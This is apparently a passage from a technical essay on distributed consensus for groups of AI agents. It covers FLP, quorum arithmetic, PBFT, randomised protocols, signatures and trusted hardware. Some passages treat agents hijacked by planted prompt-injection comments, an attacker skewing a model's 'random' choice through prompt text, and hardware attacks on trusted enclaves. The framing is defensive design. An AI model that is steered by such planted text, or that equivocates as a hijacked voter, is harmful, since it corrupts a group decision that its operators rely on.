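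No agent crashes in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to keep the agents from deciding, because B and C must be ready to decide without A. It also matters when crashes can happen. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always succeeds if a majority of agents are working at the start and none of those crashes later. In a group of seven, each agent announces itself and waits to hear from three others. It then sends its proposal and those three agents' names to the others, and waits for the same information from every agent it has heard of, directly or indirectly. Waiting is safe because the protocol assumes that an agent working at the start, and so able to announce itself, won't crash later. The agents can then identify the same core of at least four members and apply a fixed rule to their proposals.

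The delays don't have to be long, either. Decentralized Thoughts (2024) proves the theorem for a system in which messages travel in regular rounds and an adversary can delay messages from only one agent per round. The adversary can even guess which agent to delay and how, and each guess is right with probability 1/(2n). Any protocol that always stops within c rounds, even a randomised one, therefore fails with probability at least ½ × (1/(2n))^c. For seven agents and three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 5,488.

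### What the theorem does not rule out

*Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026), which promotes its own network design, objects that people routinely cite FLP as proof that distributed consensus is impossible. The theorem shows only that each deterministic protocol has at least one admissible run that never decides. In the three-agent vote, such a run needs an unlucky order of messages in every round. The vote ends as soon as A and C hear from each other first in both steps. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results do not show that such problems cannot be solved in practice, and called for more realistic timing assumptions or less strict requirements. If agents make random choices, for example, endless runs still exist but can have probability zero, as Decentralized Thoughts (2019) notes. On an ordinary network, the unlucky message order is unlikely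 to continue for long, but an attacker who can deliberately delay messages may be able to prolong it.

The theorem doesn't require a designer to give up safety either. The three-agent vote never produces conflicting decisions, however late the messages are, but it may never terminate.

FLP shows that when messages can take any length of time and one agent may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the group will ever finish. The kirancodes.me blog post *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* states the theorem as ruling out guaranteed consensus "in bounded time", which is true but much too weak. With no limit on message delay, no useful protocol can promise a decision by a fixed time, even when no agent can crash. For example, seven agents that wait for all seven votes will finish if none crash, but there is no limit on how long they may take.

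### "Safety, liveness, fault tolerance: pick two"

The same post condenses FLP into this slogan. Each of the three pairs is indeed possible in an asynchronous system:

- **Safety and liveness:** the agents wait for all seven votes, which works only if none of them crashes.
- **Safety and fault tolerance:** the three-agent vote never produces conflicting decisions despite a crash, but it may not finish.
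- **Liveness and fault tolerance:** each agent decides its own proposal without waiting for anyone, so the decisions may conflict.

But the slogan omits the conditions that the protocol is deterministic and the system asynchronous. In a synchronous system, four agents can have all three properties even if one of them lies. Agents may also crash whether or not the designer allows for it, so fault tolerance is not optional, as "pick two" suggests. The designer's choice is usually between guaranteed safety and guaranteed liveness, and a protocol without guaranteed liveness may still finish nearly every time. The post also defines safety as producing well-formed software that satisfies the user's specification. Safety in FLP concerns only whether decisions conflict, so a group could agree and still produce software that is malformed or doesn't meet the specification.

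The CAP theorem has a similar slogan, that a system can have only two of consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Suppose a network failure cuts three of the seven agents off from the other four, and both sides are asked about the customer table. The four drop the column, but the three don't know this and report that it still exists. The three can avoid a wrong answer only by not answering. Roughgarden explains that this argument is much easier than FLP because messages between the two sides may never arrive, and that it works even if no agent is faulty. FLP assumes that every message eventually arrives, but it needs at least one agent that may crash.

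### Slow agents and agents that undo each other's work

As kirancodes.me points out, an agent often reads a message only after it finishes reasoning or a tool call returns, so the delay that matters for FLP includes this time. If that delay has no limit, nobody can tell whether a silent agent has crashed or is just slow. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* explains this for processors in general.

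Suppose one of the seven agents has been silent for ten minutes. It may be working through the history of the customer table, or it may have started a script that loops forever. The other six cannot tell which. If they wait, they may wait forever, and if they decide without the seventh agent, the protocol must remain safe even if that agent votes later.

Fischer and colleagues were considering a similar problem, in which several database managers must all install a transaction or all discard it. The asynchronous protocols then in use seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", during which one slow or unreachable process could make all the others wait indefinitely. FLP implies that every such protocol has such a window. If the seven agents use a leader to count their votes, the window lasts from when the leader has the votes until it announces the result.

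The kirancodes.me post also describes two agents that repeatedly revert each other's design choices and substitute their own. This loop is not by itself an instance of FLP, because it can happen even if every message arrives immediately and neither agent can crash, conditions that make consensus easy. The agents have no rule for making a decision final, whereas in FLP an agent that has decided can never change its decision. A rule that the lower-numbered agent always chooses would end the loop. FLP becomes relevant if that agent may crash and there is no limit on how long it may take to choose, because the other agent then cannot know whether to keep waiting.

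## Making agreement finish: timeouts, randomness and failure detectors

FLP depends on three premises: message delay has no limit, agents are deterministic, and they can't tell whether a silent agent has crashed. A designer can regain termination by changing any one of these premises. Timeouts work if delay has a limit at least some of the time. Randomised protocols give up determinism. A failure detector gives each agent a possibly wrong list of the others that have crashed. In the protocols below, a bad guess about timing or an unlucky coin toss can delay a decision but can't produce conflicting decisions.

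### A limit that holds eventually

Dwork and colleagues describe two versions of partial synchrony. In one, a limit on message delay holds only after some unknown moment, which they call the global stabilisation time. In the other, the limit always holds but its value is unknown, so a protocol can make each round longer than the last until the rounds exceed the limit.

No real network stays stable forever, but the limit only has to hold until the group has decided. Dwork and colleagues' protocol for signed messages finishes within 4(n + 1) rounds after the network stabilises, or 32 rounds for seven agents. A modification reduces this to a number proportional to f.

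A cut-off that counts late agents as faulty cannot replace this model. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the cut-off is too short, every agent may soon count as faulty, and agreement then guarantees nothing. Their model does not treat a late message as a fault, and it lets only termination depend on the limit.

### Why signatures don't reduce the number

Under partial synchrony, tolerating f Byzantine agents takes at least 3f + 1 agents even if they sign every message. Suppose a protocol let six agents tolerate two Byzantine ones. Divide the six into pairs P, Q and R, and compare three runs:

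1. All six propose "reject", and R has crashed. P and Q cannot wait for R, so they decide without it, say within a minute. By validity, they reject.
2. All six propose "approve", and P has crashed. Q and R approve, again within a minute.
3. P proposes "reject", R proposes "approve", and an attacker controls Q. Messages between P and R take two minutes. Q behaves towards P exactly as in run 1, and towards R exactly as in run 2.

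In the first minute of run 3, P receives the same messages as in run 1, so it rejects. R receives the same messages as in run 2, so it approves. The argument works for any n from 3 to 3f, with one to f agents in each group.

In this attack, Q signs conflicting messages as itself. It doesn't need to forge messages from P or R, because the slow network keeps them apart. By the time P and R compare those messages and can prove that Q lied, both have already decided. A similar argument for crash faults needs only two groups of up to f agents. Each group decides alone because the other may have crashed, so the minimum is 2f + 1 agents.

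Dwork and colleagues found that signatures do help in one mixed case. If messages arrive within a known limit and only the agents' relative speeds are uncertain, 2f + 1 agents are enough. The attack above then fails, because if R is so slow that P decides first, P's messages are already waiting when R resumes. Under the usual validity rule, the result also requires a designated sender to have signed the initial values. Agents that form their own judgements have no such sender, even when their timing seems to fit, as with slow AI agents on a fast network.

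### How many votes to wait for

A quorum is the number of matching votes that a protocol needs before it acts. An agent cannot safely wait for more than n − f votes, since f agents may never vote. Two sets of n − f agents have 2n − 2f members in total, but the group has only n agents, so the sets share at least n − 2f. This overlap must be larger than f to always include a non-faulty agent, as in the proof by Pease and colleagues. The condition n − 2f > f simplifies to n > 3f.

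For seven agents and f = 2, the quorum is five. Any two sets of five share at least three agents, of which at most two are faulty. With six agents the quorum is four, and two sets of four may share only the two faulty agents, which can vote "approve" in one set and "reject" in the other.

| n | f | Quorum n − f | Smallest overlap | Non-faulty agents in the overlap, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
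| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Many descriptions give the quorum as 2f + 1, which equals n − f only when n is exactly 3f + 1. A company that adds an eighth agent but leaves the quorum at five makes its group unsafe, because two sets of five out of eight may share only the two hijacked agents. A simple majority is also unsafe, because two majorities of four out of seven may share only one agent, which an attacker may control.

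### PBFT

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a protocol on this arithmetic, now called PBFT. It keeps several copies of a service identical by making every copy execute the same requests in the same order. One agent leads at a time, and the period under one leader is called a view. If the seven agents are numbered 0 to 6, agent 0 leads view 0, agent 1 leads view 1, and so on until agent 0 leads again in view 7.

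A request passes through three phases:

1. **Pre-prepare.** The leader gives the request a sequence number and sends this assignment to the other six agents.
2. **Prepare.** An agent accepts the assignment unless it has already accepted a different request with the same number in the same view. It then sends a "prepare" message to everyone. An agent has prepared the request once it holds the leader's assignment and four matching "prepare" messages, which together show the support of five agents.
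3. **Commit.** An agent that has prepared the request sends everyone a "commit" message. Once it holds five of these, including its own, it executes the request as soon as it has executed all earlier ones.

Whoever made the request accepts a result after receiving it from three agents, since at least one of the three is non-faulty.

If the leader sends different requests under the same number, at most one of them can gather five supporters. The prepare phase therefore rules out conflicts within a view. The commit phase is necessary because the leader may change. Suppose agents executed a request as soon as they had prepared it. Agent 3 might be the only one to prepare and execute a request before a network failure cuts it off, and the next leader, unaware of this, could give the same number to a different request. With the commit phase, agent 3 executes the request only after five agents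 report having prepared it. At least three of them are non-faulty, and a new leader that hears from five of the seven agents hears from at least one of those three.

One request takes 6 + 36 + 42 = 84 messages when nothing goes wrong, and ordinary code can handle all of them. Castro and Liskov measured a replicated file system that ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. Their software could not yet change leaders, so the figure applies to runs with a working leader. The longer journal version, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, reports results from 2% faster to 24% slower with four and seven copies.

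### Replacing the leader

A hijacked leader can stop the group by sending nothing. Every other agent starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the agent has executed the request, the agent stops taking part in the current view and asks for the next one. Its message includes proof of every recent request it has prepared. The next leader waits until it has such messages from five agents, counting itself. For each sequence number, it proposes again the request prepared in the latest view, and it fills any gap with an empty request. It also sends the messages it based these choices on. The others repeat the calculation, so a hijacked new leader can't quietly drop a request that some agent has already executed.

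Three rules keep the agents from changing leaders endlessly or at different times:

- An agent starts the timer for the new view only after five agents have asked for that view. If the new leader fails too, the agent doubles the timeout for the next one.
- An agent that receives requests for a later view from f + 1 others, here three, joins them even if its own timer is still running.
- Fewer than f + 1 agents cannot force a change, so the two hijacked agents can't remove a working leader by complaining about it.

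Because the leader role rotates, at most two consecutive leaders are faulty, so the group makes progress unless message delays keep growing faster than the timeouts. Castro and Liskov consider that unlikely in a real system, provided that attacks on the network eventually end and someone eventually repairs network faults.

Earlier systems used timeouts more dangerously, to expel slow members from the group. Castro and Liskov point out that an attacker can then delay non-faulty members until the others expel them, which is generally easier than taking control of them. An orchestrator that drops unresponsive AI agents and recalculates the quorum has the same weakness. If an attacker who has hijacked two of seven agents gives two others an enormous file to read, the orchestrator may drop those two. The group then has five agents, two of them hijacked, but it would need seven to tolerate two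 hijacked agents.

### Using PBFT for a vote

PBFT requires deterministic copies, meaning that the same request in the same state always gives the same result. Because a language model's answers vary, seven agents that each consult one while executing a request may end up in different states. Castro and Liskov describe an extra step for values that may differ between copies. The leader collects authenticated values from 2f + 1 agents and sends the set through the three phases. Every agent then applies the same fixed calculation to that set.

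For the database change, each agent first consults its model and signs its vote. The leader collects five votes, the group agrees on that set, and ordinary code takes the majority. If all five non-faulty agents vote "reject", at least three of the collected votes are "reject", so the result is "reject", as the usual validity rule requires.

A hijacked leader can still choose which votes to include. If four non-faulty agents vote "reject" and one votes "approve", the leader can combine that one approval with the two from the hijacked agents and include only two rejections, so the change passes three to two. This doesn't violate validity, because the non-faulty agents were not unanimous. A designer who fears wrong approvals more than wrong rejections can require all five collected votes to be "approve", which guarantees that at least three non-faulty agents approved. The two hijacked agents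 may then be able to block a change that every other agent supports.

### Tossing a coin

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, keeps the asynchronous model and drops determinism instead. His protocol for crash faults works in rounds:

1. Each agent sends its current preference to all and waits for n − f preferences. If more than half of the group prefers the same value, the agent nominates it. Otherwise it nominates nothing.
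2. Each agent sends its nomination, or the lack of one, to all and again waits for n − f messages.
3. An agent that holds more than f nominations for a value decides that value. An agent that holds at least one adopts the value as its new preference. An agent that holds none tosses a coin to choose its new preference.

The vote between A, B and C that could go on forever followed the same rules, except that an agent without a nomination always switched to "reject", as B did in every round of the unlucky message order. If B tosses a coin instead, it switches to "approve" half the time. All three then agree, and they decide in the next round. The same message order can still repeat, but the chance that B's coin lands on "reject" ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

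Agents that all start with the same preference decide on it within one round, so the coin can't override them. The coin can settle a split vote, and although the validity rule permits this, the owner of the database may not like it.

Byzantine agents can send false nominations, so Ben-Or's second protocol uses higher thresholds and needs n > 5f.

| Step | Crash faults | Seven agents, two crashes | Byzantine faults | Eleven agents, two Byzantine |
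|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to wait for | n − f | 5 | n − f | 9 |
| Matching preferences needed to nominate | more than n/2 | 4 | more than (n + f)/2 | 7 |
| Nominations needed to adopt a value | 1 | 1 | f + 1 | 3 |
| Nominations needed to decide | more than f | 3 | more than (n + f)/2 | 7 |

The factor of five comes from the case where all non-faulty agents agree. An agent waits for n − f messages, and up to f of those may be false, so as few as n − 2f may be true. The true messages alone must exceed the nomination threshold of (n + f)/2, so n − 2f > (n + f)/2, which simplifies to n > 5f. Seven agents therefore tolerate only one Byzantine member under this protocol.

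Ben-Or did not know whether this requirement was the best possible. Bracha improved it to n > 3f in *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987), which matches the known lower bound. His agents send every message through a broadcast protocol that filters out some of what Byzantine agents send, which makes those agents appear to behave much like crashed ones. Dwork and colleagues use a broadcast with a similar purpose, in which agents repeat what they received and accept a message only after n − f of them have repeated it. With seven agents, the threshold is again five, so a hijacked agent cannot get conflicting versions of a message accepted.

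### Separate coins and a shared one

Ben-Or warned that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the size of the group, although it stays constant if f is at most about the square root of n. In a bad case, the group can progress only if all the agents that toss a coin get the same result. The chance of this is 1 in 16 with five agents tossing, but about 1 in 17 million with 25.

A shared coin gives everyone the same result, at least with some fixed probability, so the expected number of rounds no longer has to grow with the group. *Concurrent Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Expected-Constant Rounds, Revisited* (Cohen, Forghani and colleagues) describes a version in which the agents don't learn whether their coins matched. *Random Oracles in Constantinople* (Cachin, Kursawe and Shoup, 2000) constructs a shared coin with cryptography. In a typical scheme of this kind, each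 agent holds a share of a secret key and releases its part of a signature for the current round. Enough parts together determine the coin, and a small group of hijacked agents can't predict it. The key shares have to be distributed beforehand.

Replacing independent coins with a shared coin isn't safe in every protocol. In *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, Aguilera and Toueg (2012) considered an attacker who can read every message and past coin toss and control the order of delivery. They proved that Ben-Or's crash protocol works against this attacker for any f below n/2 if the coins are independent. With a perfect shared coin and f of at least n/3, the attacker can prevent termination with probability at least one half. In a group of seven agents, this problem arises if the protocol is set to tolerate three crashes, but not two.

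### Why the coin should come from code

The proof by Aguilera and Toueg assumes independent bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. Asking a language model to choose "approve" or "reject" at random does not guarantee either property. The odds depend on the model and the prompt, and may be far from even. Agents with the same model and similar prompts may favour the same answer, and an attacker who can plant text in the prompt may be able to shift the odds. If the software always picks the model's most probable answer, the choice may not be random.

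In the vote between A, B and C, suppose B's model outputs "reject" 99 times out of 100. With the unlucky message order, B takes 100 rounds on average to switch to "approve". If the model always outputs "reject", the protocol is deterministic again and the vote may never end.

Ordinary code can draw a random bit from the operating system's cryptographic random-number generator with almost no computation. It should draw the bit only when the agent reaches the step that needs it, because an attacker who knows the result in advance can arrange the messages to exploit it. The agent should use the model's judgement for its initial proposal.

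### Failure detectors

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, keep the protocol deterministic and add a component to each agent that lists the others it suspects of having crashed. The component may be wrong, may change its mind, and may disagree with those of other agents. They proved that consensus is possible when a majority of agents are non-faulty and the detectors have two properties:

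- **Completeness:** from some moment on, every crashed agent is permanently on the list of some non-faulty agent.
- **Accuracy:** from some moment on, at least one non-faulty agent is on no non-faulty agent's list.

These are weak requirements. The detectors can make infinitely many mistakes, and every non-faulty agent but one can go on and off the lists forever. Chandra and Toueg cite a companion proof that, with a majority of non-faulty agents, no weaker information about crashes is enough for consensus. If the detectors don't meet the requirements, the group may never decide, but it still won't make conflicting decisions.

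A typical detector relies on regular "I am alive" messages. If agent A hears nothing from agent B before a timeout, it adds B to its list. If B's message arrives later, A removes B and waits longer next time. This works if message delays eventually stay below the growing timeouts. In a fully asynchronous system, no detector can guarantee both properties, because that would make possible what FLP rules out. In practice, a failure detector therefore keeps the timing assumptions in a separate component, where engineers can adjust them without changing the consensus protocol.

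If the program surrounding an AI agent keeps sending "I am alive" messages while a tool call hangs forever, the other agents never suspect the agent, even though it will never vote. PBFT avoids this by using a timer that stops only when an agent has executed the request.

Detecting lies also requires different evidence from detecting silence. A list of silent agents never includes a hijacked agent that equivocates but answers promptly, though every such list may include a non-faulty agent that is reading a long file. Chandra and Toueg's result covers only crashes, so it doesn't allow a group to tolerate three liars out of seven. Catching equivocation requires comparing what different agents received, and some faults leave nothing to compare. Castro and Liskov note that a Byzantine copy "may appear to behave properly even when broken", so they restart copies on a schedule, whether or not they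 are suspected. The equivalent for an AI agent is a restart with an empty context and new keys, but this won't help if the agent reads the same planted comment again.

### Choosing for AI agents

A leader-based protocol with growing timeouts, such as PBFT, suits most groups that may include a hijacked agent, because it takes few messages in the normal case and the model provider's outages usually end. A randomised protocol is better if an attacker can keep delaying whichever agent is the leader, because it doesn't rely on a leader or a timeout. However, the number of rounds it takes is unpredictable, and a shared coin must be set up in advance. A crash-only protocol with a failure detector needs only 2f + 1 agents, but it is suitable only if the designer can rule out hijacking.

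Response times vary less if the models finish before the protocol starts. Each agent gets a generous deadline for its judgement. If the model has not answered by then, the agent's code votes "reject", and the agent is still following the protocol. The remaining messages pass between ordinary programs and can have a timeout of a couple of seconds. If the first two leaders are hijacked and silent, the group loses about four seconds, instead of the three minutes it would lose with a 90-second timeout designed for model calls.

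The slowest successful responses in past logs, including those from busy periods, are a sensible starting point for both limits. An average is a poor guide because the timeout has to accommodate the slow cases. The logs also help to show when a timeout is wrong:

| Log entry | Timeout too short | Timeout too long |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of leader | Frequent, even when the leader is working | Rare, each after a long silence |
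| Messages from the replaced leader | Arrive shortly after the change | Usually none, because it really had crashed |
| Suspected agents | Many, and most soon come off the list | Few, and they stay on the list |
| Decisions | None for long periods while the view number rises | Either quick or delayed by about one full timeout |
| Judgements | Many automatic "reject" votes, with the model's answer arriving just afterwards | Votes held up by calls that never return |

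With doubling timeouts, a starting value that is too short causes a burst of leader changes that stops by itself. If the burst returns every time the timeout is reset, the starting value needs to be higher. An outage at a shared model provider can look similar, but then all agents start responding late at the same time, and the delays are much longer than usual.

A timeout that is too long also lets a hijacked leader slow the group down. If the limit is ten minutes, the leader can wait nine before proposing each request and never lose its position. Decisions then take nine minutes under that leader and seconds under the others, but no timeouts appear in the log. Engineers should therefore record decision times separately for each leader.

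## Tolerating a third or more: signatures, trusted hardware and unequal thresholds

A group can tolerate Byzantine agents in a third or more of its members if the designer makes an extra assumption or accepts a weaker guarantee. Each option has its own bound and its own way of failing:

| What the designer assumes | What the group can then do | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sign their messages, and every message meets a known deadline | Distribute one agent's order consistently for any f below n, or vote with n ≥ 2f + 1 | Non-faulty agents may decide differently |
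| Agents sign their messages, and a component in each agent never signs two conflicting ones | Agree on some member's proposal with n ≥ 2f + 1 | One broken component can split the group |
| At most k agents ever hold up a decision | Avoid conflicting decisions with fewer than n − 2k liars | The group stops until enough agents respond |
| At most tₛ agents are faulty while messages are on time, and at most tₐ when they are late | Vote if tₐ + 2tₛ < n | No guarantee |

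### Signatures and firm deadlines

If agents sign their messages and message delay has a known limit, a commander's order can reach all non-faulty agents consistently, however many of the others are hijacked. The standard protocol is Dolev–Strong, named after a 1983 journal paper, though *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) had already presented it.

Decentralized Thoughts (2019) begins with a simpler protocol that fails. Let f = 1 and let A be the commander. In round 1, A signs its order and sends it to everyone. In round 2, every agent forwards what it received. An agent obeys if it has seen exactly one signed order and rejects otherwise. If A sends conflicting orders in round 1, everyone sees both and rejects. But a hijacked A can stay silent in round 1 and send "approve" to B alone in round 2. B has no round left to forward the order, so B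 approves and the others reject.

Dolev–Strong prevents this by demanding more signatures the later a message arrives:

1. In round 1, the commander signs its order and sends it to everyone.
2. An agent accepts an order that arrives in round k only if it carries valid signatures from k different agents, including the commander.
3. An agent that accepts a new order before the last round adds its own signature and sends the order to everyone in the next round. It does this for at most two different orders.
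4. After round f + 1, an agent that has accepted exactly one order obeys it. An agent that has accepted none, or more than one, rejects.

B now ignores A's late order because it has one signature and needs two. An agent that accepts an order before the last round still has time to pass it on. An order accepted in round f + 1 carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one non-faulty agent has signed it and already sent it to everyone. Each agent needs to forward only two orders, because anyone who holds two will reject any others. A non-faulty commander signs only one order, and nobody can forge its signature on another.

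Each agent sends at most two messages to every other agent, so thirteen agents need at most 312 messages per order, compared with 108,384 for the oral-messages algorithm. The number of rounds doesn't fall, because Dolev and Strong proved that the minimum of f + 1 applies even with signatures.

Lamport and colleagues had published a very similar algorithm, but according to Decentralized Thoughts, their paper doesn't seem to say explicitly that agents must reject a chain of signatures that arrives too late. Any implementation should include that check.

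Late messages are more dangerous here than in PBFT. Suppose all seven agents are non-faulty and the commander orders "approve", but an outage cuts agent C off until after the last round. The other six approve, but C rejects. Under PBFT, C would have learned the decision late instead of rejecting.

### Why a vote still needs a non-faulty majority

The seven agents can vote by running Dolev–Strong once for each agent's proposal and taking the majority, as with oral messages. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (Blum, Katz and Loss, 2019) uses a vote of this kind and shows that all non-faulty agents reach the same result however many others are faulty, but that validity holds only if fewer than half are faulty. If four hijacked agents propose "approve" and three non-faulty ones propose "reject", the non-faulty agents all see the same four-to-three majority and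 approve.

A better counting rule cannot fix this. Suppose three agents propose "reject", four propose "approve", and all seven otherwise follow the protocol. Validity requires "reject" if the four are hijacked and "approve" if the three are. The messages are identical in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) gives both limits, f < n for distributing one agent's value and f < n/2 for agreement among agents with values of their own.

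A program outside the group that reads its decision also needs a majority of the agents to be non-faulty. Suppose a deployment tool asks the seven agents what they decided, then runs the database change. Agents in Dolev–Strong accept or refuse an order according to when it arrived, but an agent cannot prove to an outsider when it received a message, as Decentralized Thoughts points out. The tool could instead require f + 1 signatures on the result, as *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) does, so that at least one comes from a non-faulty agent. Faulty agents may not sign, so there must be at least f + 1 non-faulty agents to guarantee enough signatures, which again means n ≥ 2f + 1.

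Sridhar, Tas and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, trace an apparent contradiction in the literature to this difference. Some papers say consensus can survive 99% Byzantine members, and others say it cannot survive 50%. The higher figure holds only for readers that are always online and forward what they receive. Readers that only listen are open to what they call a split-brain attack. To tolerate three faulty agents out of seven, the deployment tool must accept a decision that any four agents consistently support. Four hijacked agents can therefore show one tool a complete run that ends in approval and another tool a complete run that ends in rejection.

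A designer can avoid the problem by making the deployment tool a member that takes part in every round. If that isn't possible, it still helps if readers forward messages to one another. Sridhar and colleagues give a protocol for sometimes-offline readers that keeps safety with 99% Byzantine members, but keeps liveness only up to 49%.

### Components that cannot sign twice

Signatures alone don't lower the 3f + 1 requirement under partial synchrony, because a hijacked agent can sign conflicting messages while network delays keep the recipients from comparing them. Designers can prevent this by giving each agent a trusted component that the agent's software cannot alter. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, by Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, discusses two designs. Attested append-only memory (A2M) is a log that lets an agent add entries but not change existing ones. TrInc needs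 only a counter that never goes down and a key for signing messages together with the counter's values.

To send a vote, an agent passes it to the component, which raises the counter by one and signs the vote together with the new value. Suppose a hijacked agent F gets "approve" signed with the number 12 and "reject" with 13, then sends the approval to B and the rejection to C. C accepts F's messages only in counter order, with no gaps, so it cannot act on the rejection until it has received the approval.

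The counter lowers the requirement to 2f + 1 agents. With five agents and f = 2, the quorum is three, and two quorums may share only one agent. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) points out that this shared agent may be Byzantine. Without the counter, it could support "approve" in one quorum and "reject" in the other. The counter limits it to one statement per number, so two conflicting values cannot both reach a quorum. MinBFT, a protocol built on such a counter, tolerates one Byzantine agent with three agents instead of PBFT's four, and *DuoBFT* (2020) notes that it also saves one phase of messages.

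### What preventing equivocation leaves open

In 2012, Clement and colleagues proved that preventing equivocation doesn't reduce the number of agents an asynchronous system needs unless agents can also pass on proof of who sent a message. Suppose agents A, B and C have only authenticated channels, and A is the commander. If A orders "approve", B obeys, and A crashes before C receives the order, C must follow B's report, or B and C, the two non-faulty agents, would disagree.

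Now suppose A is non-faulty and orders "reject", but its messages to C are slow and a hijacked B reports that A ordered "approve". C receives the same messages as before, so it approves while A rejects. B lied consistently, so it never equivocated. Signed orders would have stopped B, because it could not have forged A's signature on an "approve".

A channel that delivers every message to the whole group is a stronger tool. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) note in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* that n > 2f is enough with such a channel. B's lie would then fail because C would hear A's order directly.

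Clement and colleagues also proved that, with both non-equivocation and signatures, a designer can convert any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine agents, without adding members. Each message carries the signed inputs that led to it, and the receiver reruns the sender's program to check that the message follows from them. Clement and colleagues concede that this is not practical as it stands, because each agent has to replay almost the entire system.

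The replay also cannot confirm that an AI agent's model really judged the change to be safe, only that the agent's code counted the votes correctly. The model's judgement enters the protocol as an outside input, which the conversion treats as valid.

Even a perfect counter therefore doesn't give 2f + 1 agents a reliable vote when messages may be late. Suppose there are five agents and f = 2. Agent A proposes "reject", X1 and X2 propose "approve", and Y1 and Y2 are silent. The silent pair may have crashed, so the other three must decide without them. But each has to allow for two other possibilities:

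- X1 and X2 are hijacked, and Y1 and Y2 are slow agents that also propose "reject". Every non-faulty agent then proposes "reject", so A must reject.
- A is hijacked, and Y1 and Y2 are slow agents that propose "approve". Every non-faulty agent then proposes "approve", so X1 and X2 must approve.

If Y1 and Y2 have in fact crashed and the other three are all non-faulty, A rejects while X1 and X2 approve, which violates agreement even though no member has signed two conflicting messages. The same argument works for every n from 3 to 3f. A vote under partial synchrony therefore needs 3f + 1 members, with or without trusted hardware, if its result must match the non-faulty agents' verdict whenever they are unanimous. Trusted hardware does reduce the number of members needed for a replicated database, because they only have to put clients' requests in the same order. Five AI reviewers with trusted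 counters can likewise agree on one member's verdict, but that member may be hijacked.

Researchers also dispute whether protocols with 2f + 1 members are worth using even where they apply. Gupta and colleagues alleged that these protocols have problems with responsiveness, safety and parallelism, and preferred to use trusted components to speed up groups of 3f + 1. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) replies that the responsiveness problem is not specific to trusted components and that designers can fix it without adding members.

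### How far to trust the hardware

*uBFT* (2022) states that the 2f + 1 bound requires the trusted component to fail only by crashing. Suppose a group of five agents uses a quorum of three, and an attacker extracts the signing key from one hijacked agent's component. That agent can form one quorum with two of the others to approve a proposal and another with the remaining two to reject it, so a group that should tolerate two hijacked agents fails because of one. Five agents running PBFT with a quorum of four would have tolerated that agent without special hardware.

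*Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* places the counter in a protected area of a server processor. Such an area uses an attestation key to sign statements about the code it is running. Even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to access its contents, but researchers have broken this protection repeatedly since 2025.

Some of the attacks need physical access. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, which uses a device between a memory module and the motherboard. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because AMD considers physical attacks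 out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that this hardware is supposed to withstand physical access.

A similar attack called DDRop needs a device that costs under $200. According to The Hacker News, the designs it defeats don't guarantee that the processor reads the latest data written to memory, a property called freshness. Freshness matters for a counter because an attacker who can restore an old value can get a second message signed with the same number.

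Other attacks need only software, and three from 2026 affect SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines:

- Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, show that an operator who leaves simultaneous multithreading switched on undermines the integrity of the protected machine.
- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, gain read and write access to protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%.
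- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys, by running code on outdated firmware.

The component can still help against prompt injection, because a planted comment can change how an agent votes but doesn't by itself give the attacker control of the server's firmware. The hardware is a much weaker defence against the cloud provider or anyone who has taken over the host. If prompt injection is the main concern, a small signing service outside the agents' reach may do the same job, provided it signs only one vote per agent for each database change. The designer then has to assume that nobody can take over the service.

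### Separate limits for lying and blocking

PBFT uses the same limit, f, for agents that lie and agents that fail to vote, but a designer can set the two limits separately. If the group must be able to decide even when k agents fail to vote, its quorum can be no larger than n − k. Two quorums of that size share at least n − 2k agents, so the group cannot make conflicting decisions if fewer than n − 2k agents are Byzantine.

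With ten agents and k = 1, the quorum is nine, and any two quorums share at least eight agents. If seven agents lie, at least one of those eight is still honest, so the group remains safe.

| Agents that may block, k | Quorum | Smallest overlap | Liars tolerated for safety, partial synchrony | Liars tolerated for safety, synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
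| 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last column follows from a result of Sridhar and colleagues for readers that only listen. With firm deadlines, a quorum needs only one non-faulty member, because that member learns of any conflicting proposal in time to prevent a decision. The number of liars plus k must then be less than n, whereas under partial synchrony the number of liars plus 2k must be less than n.

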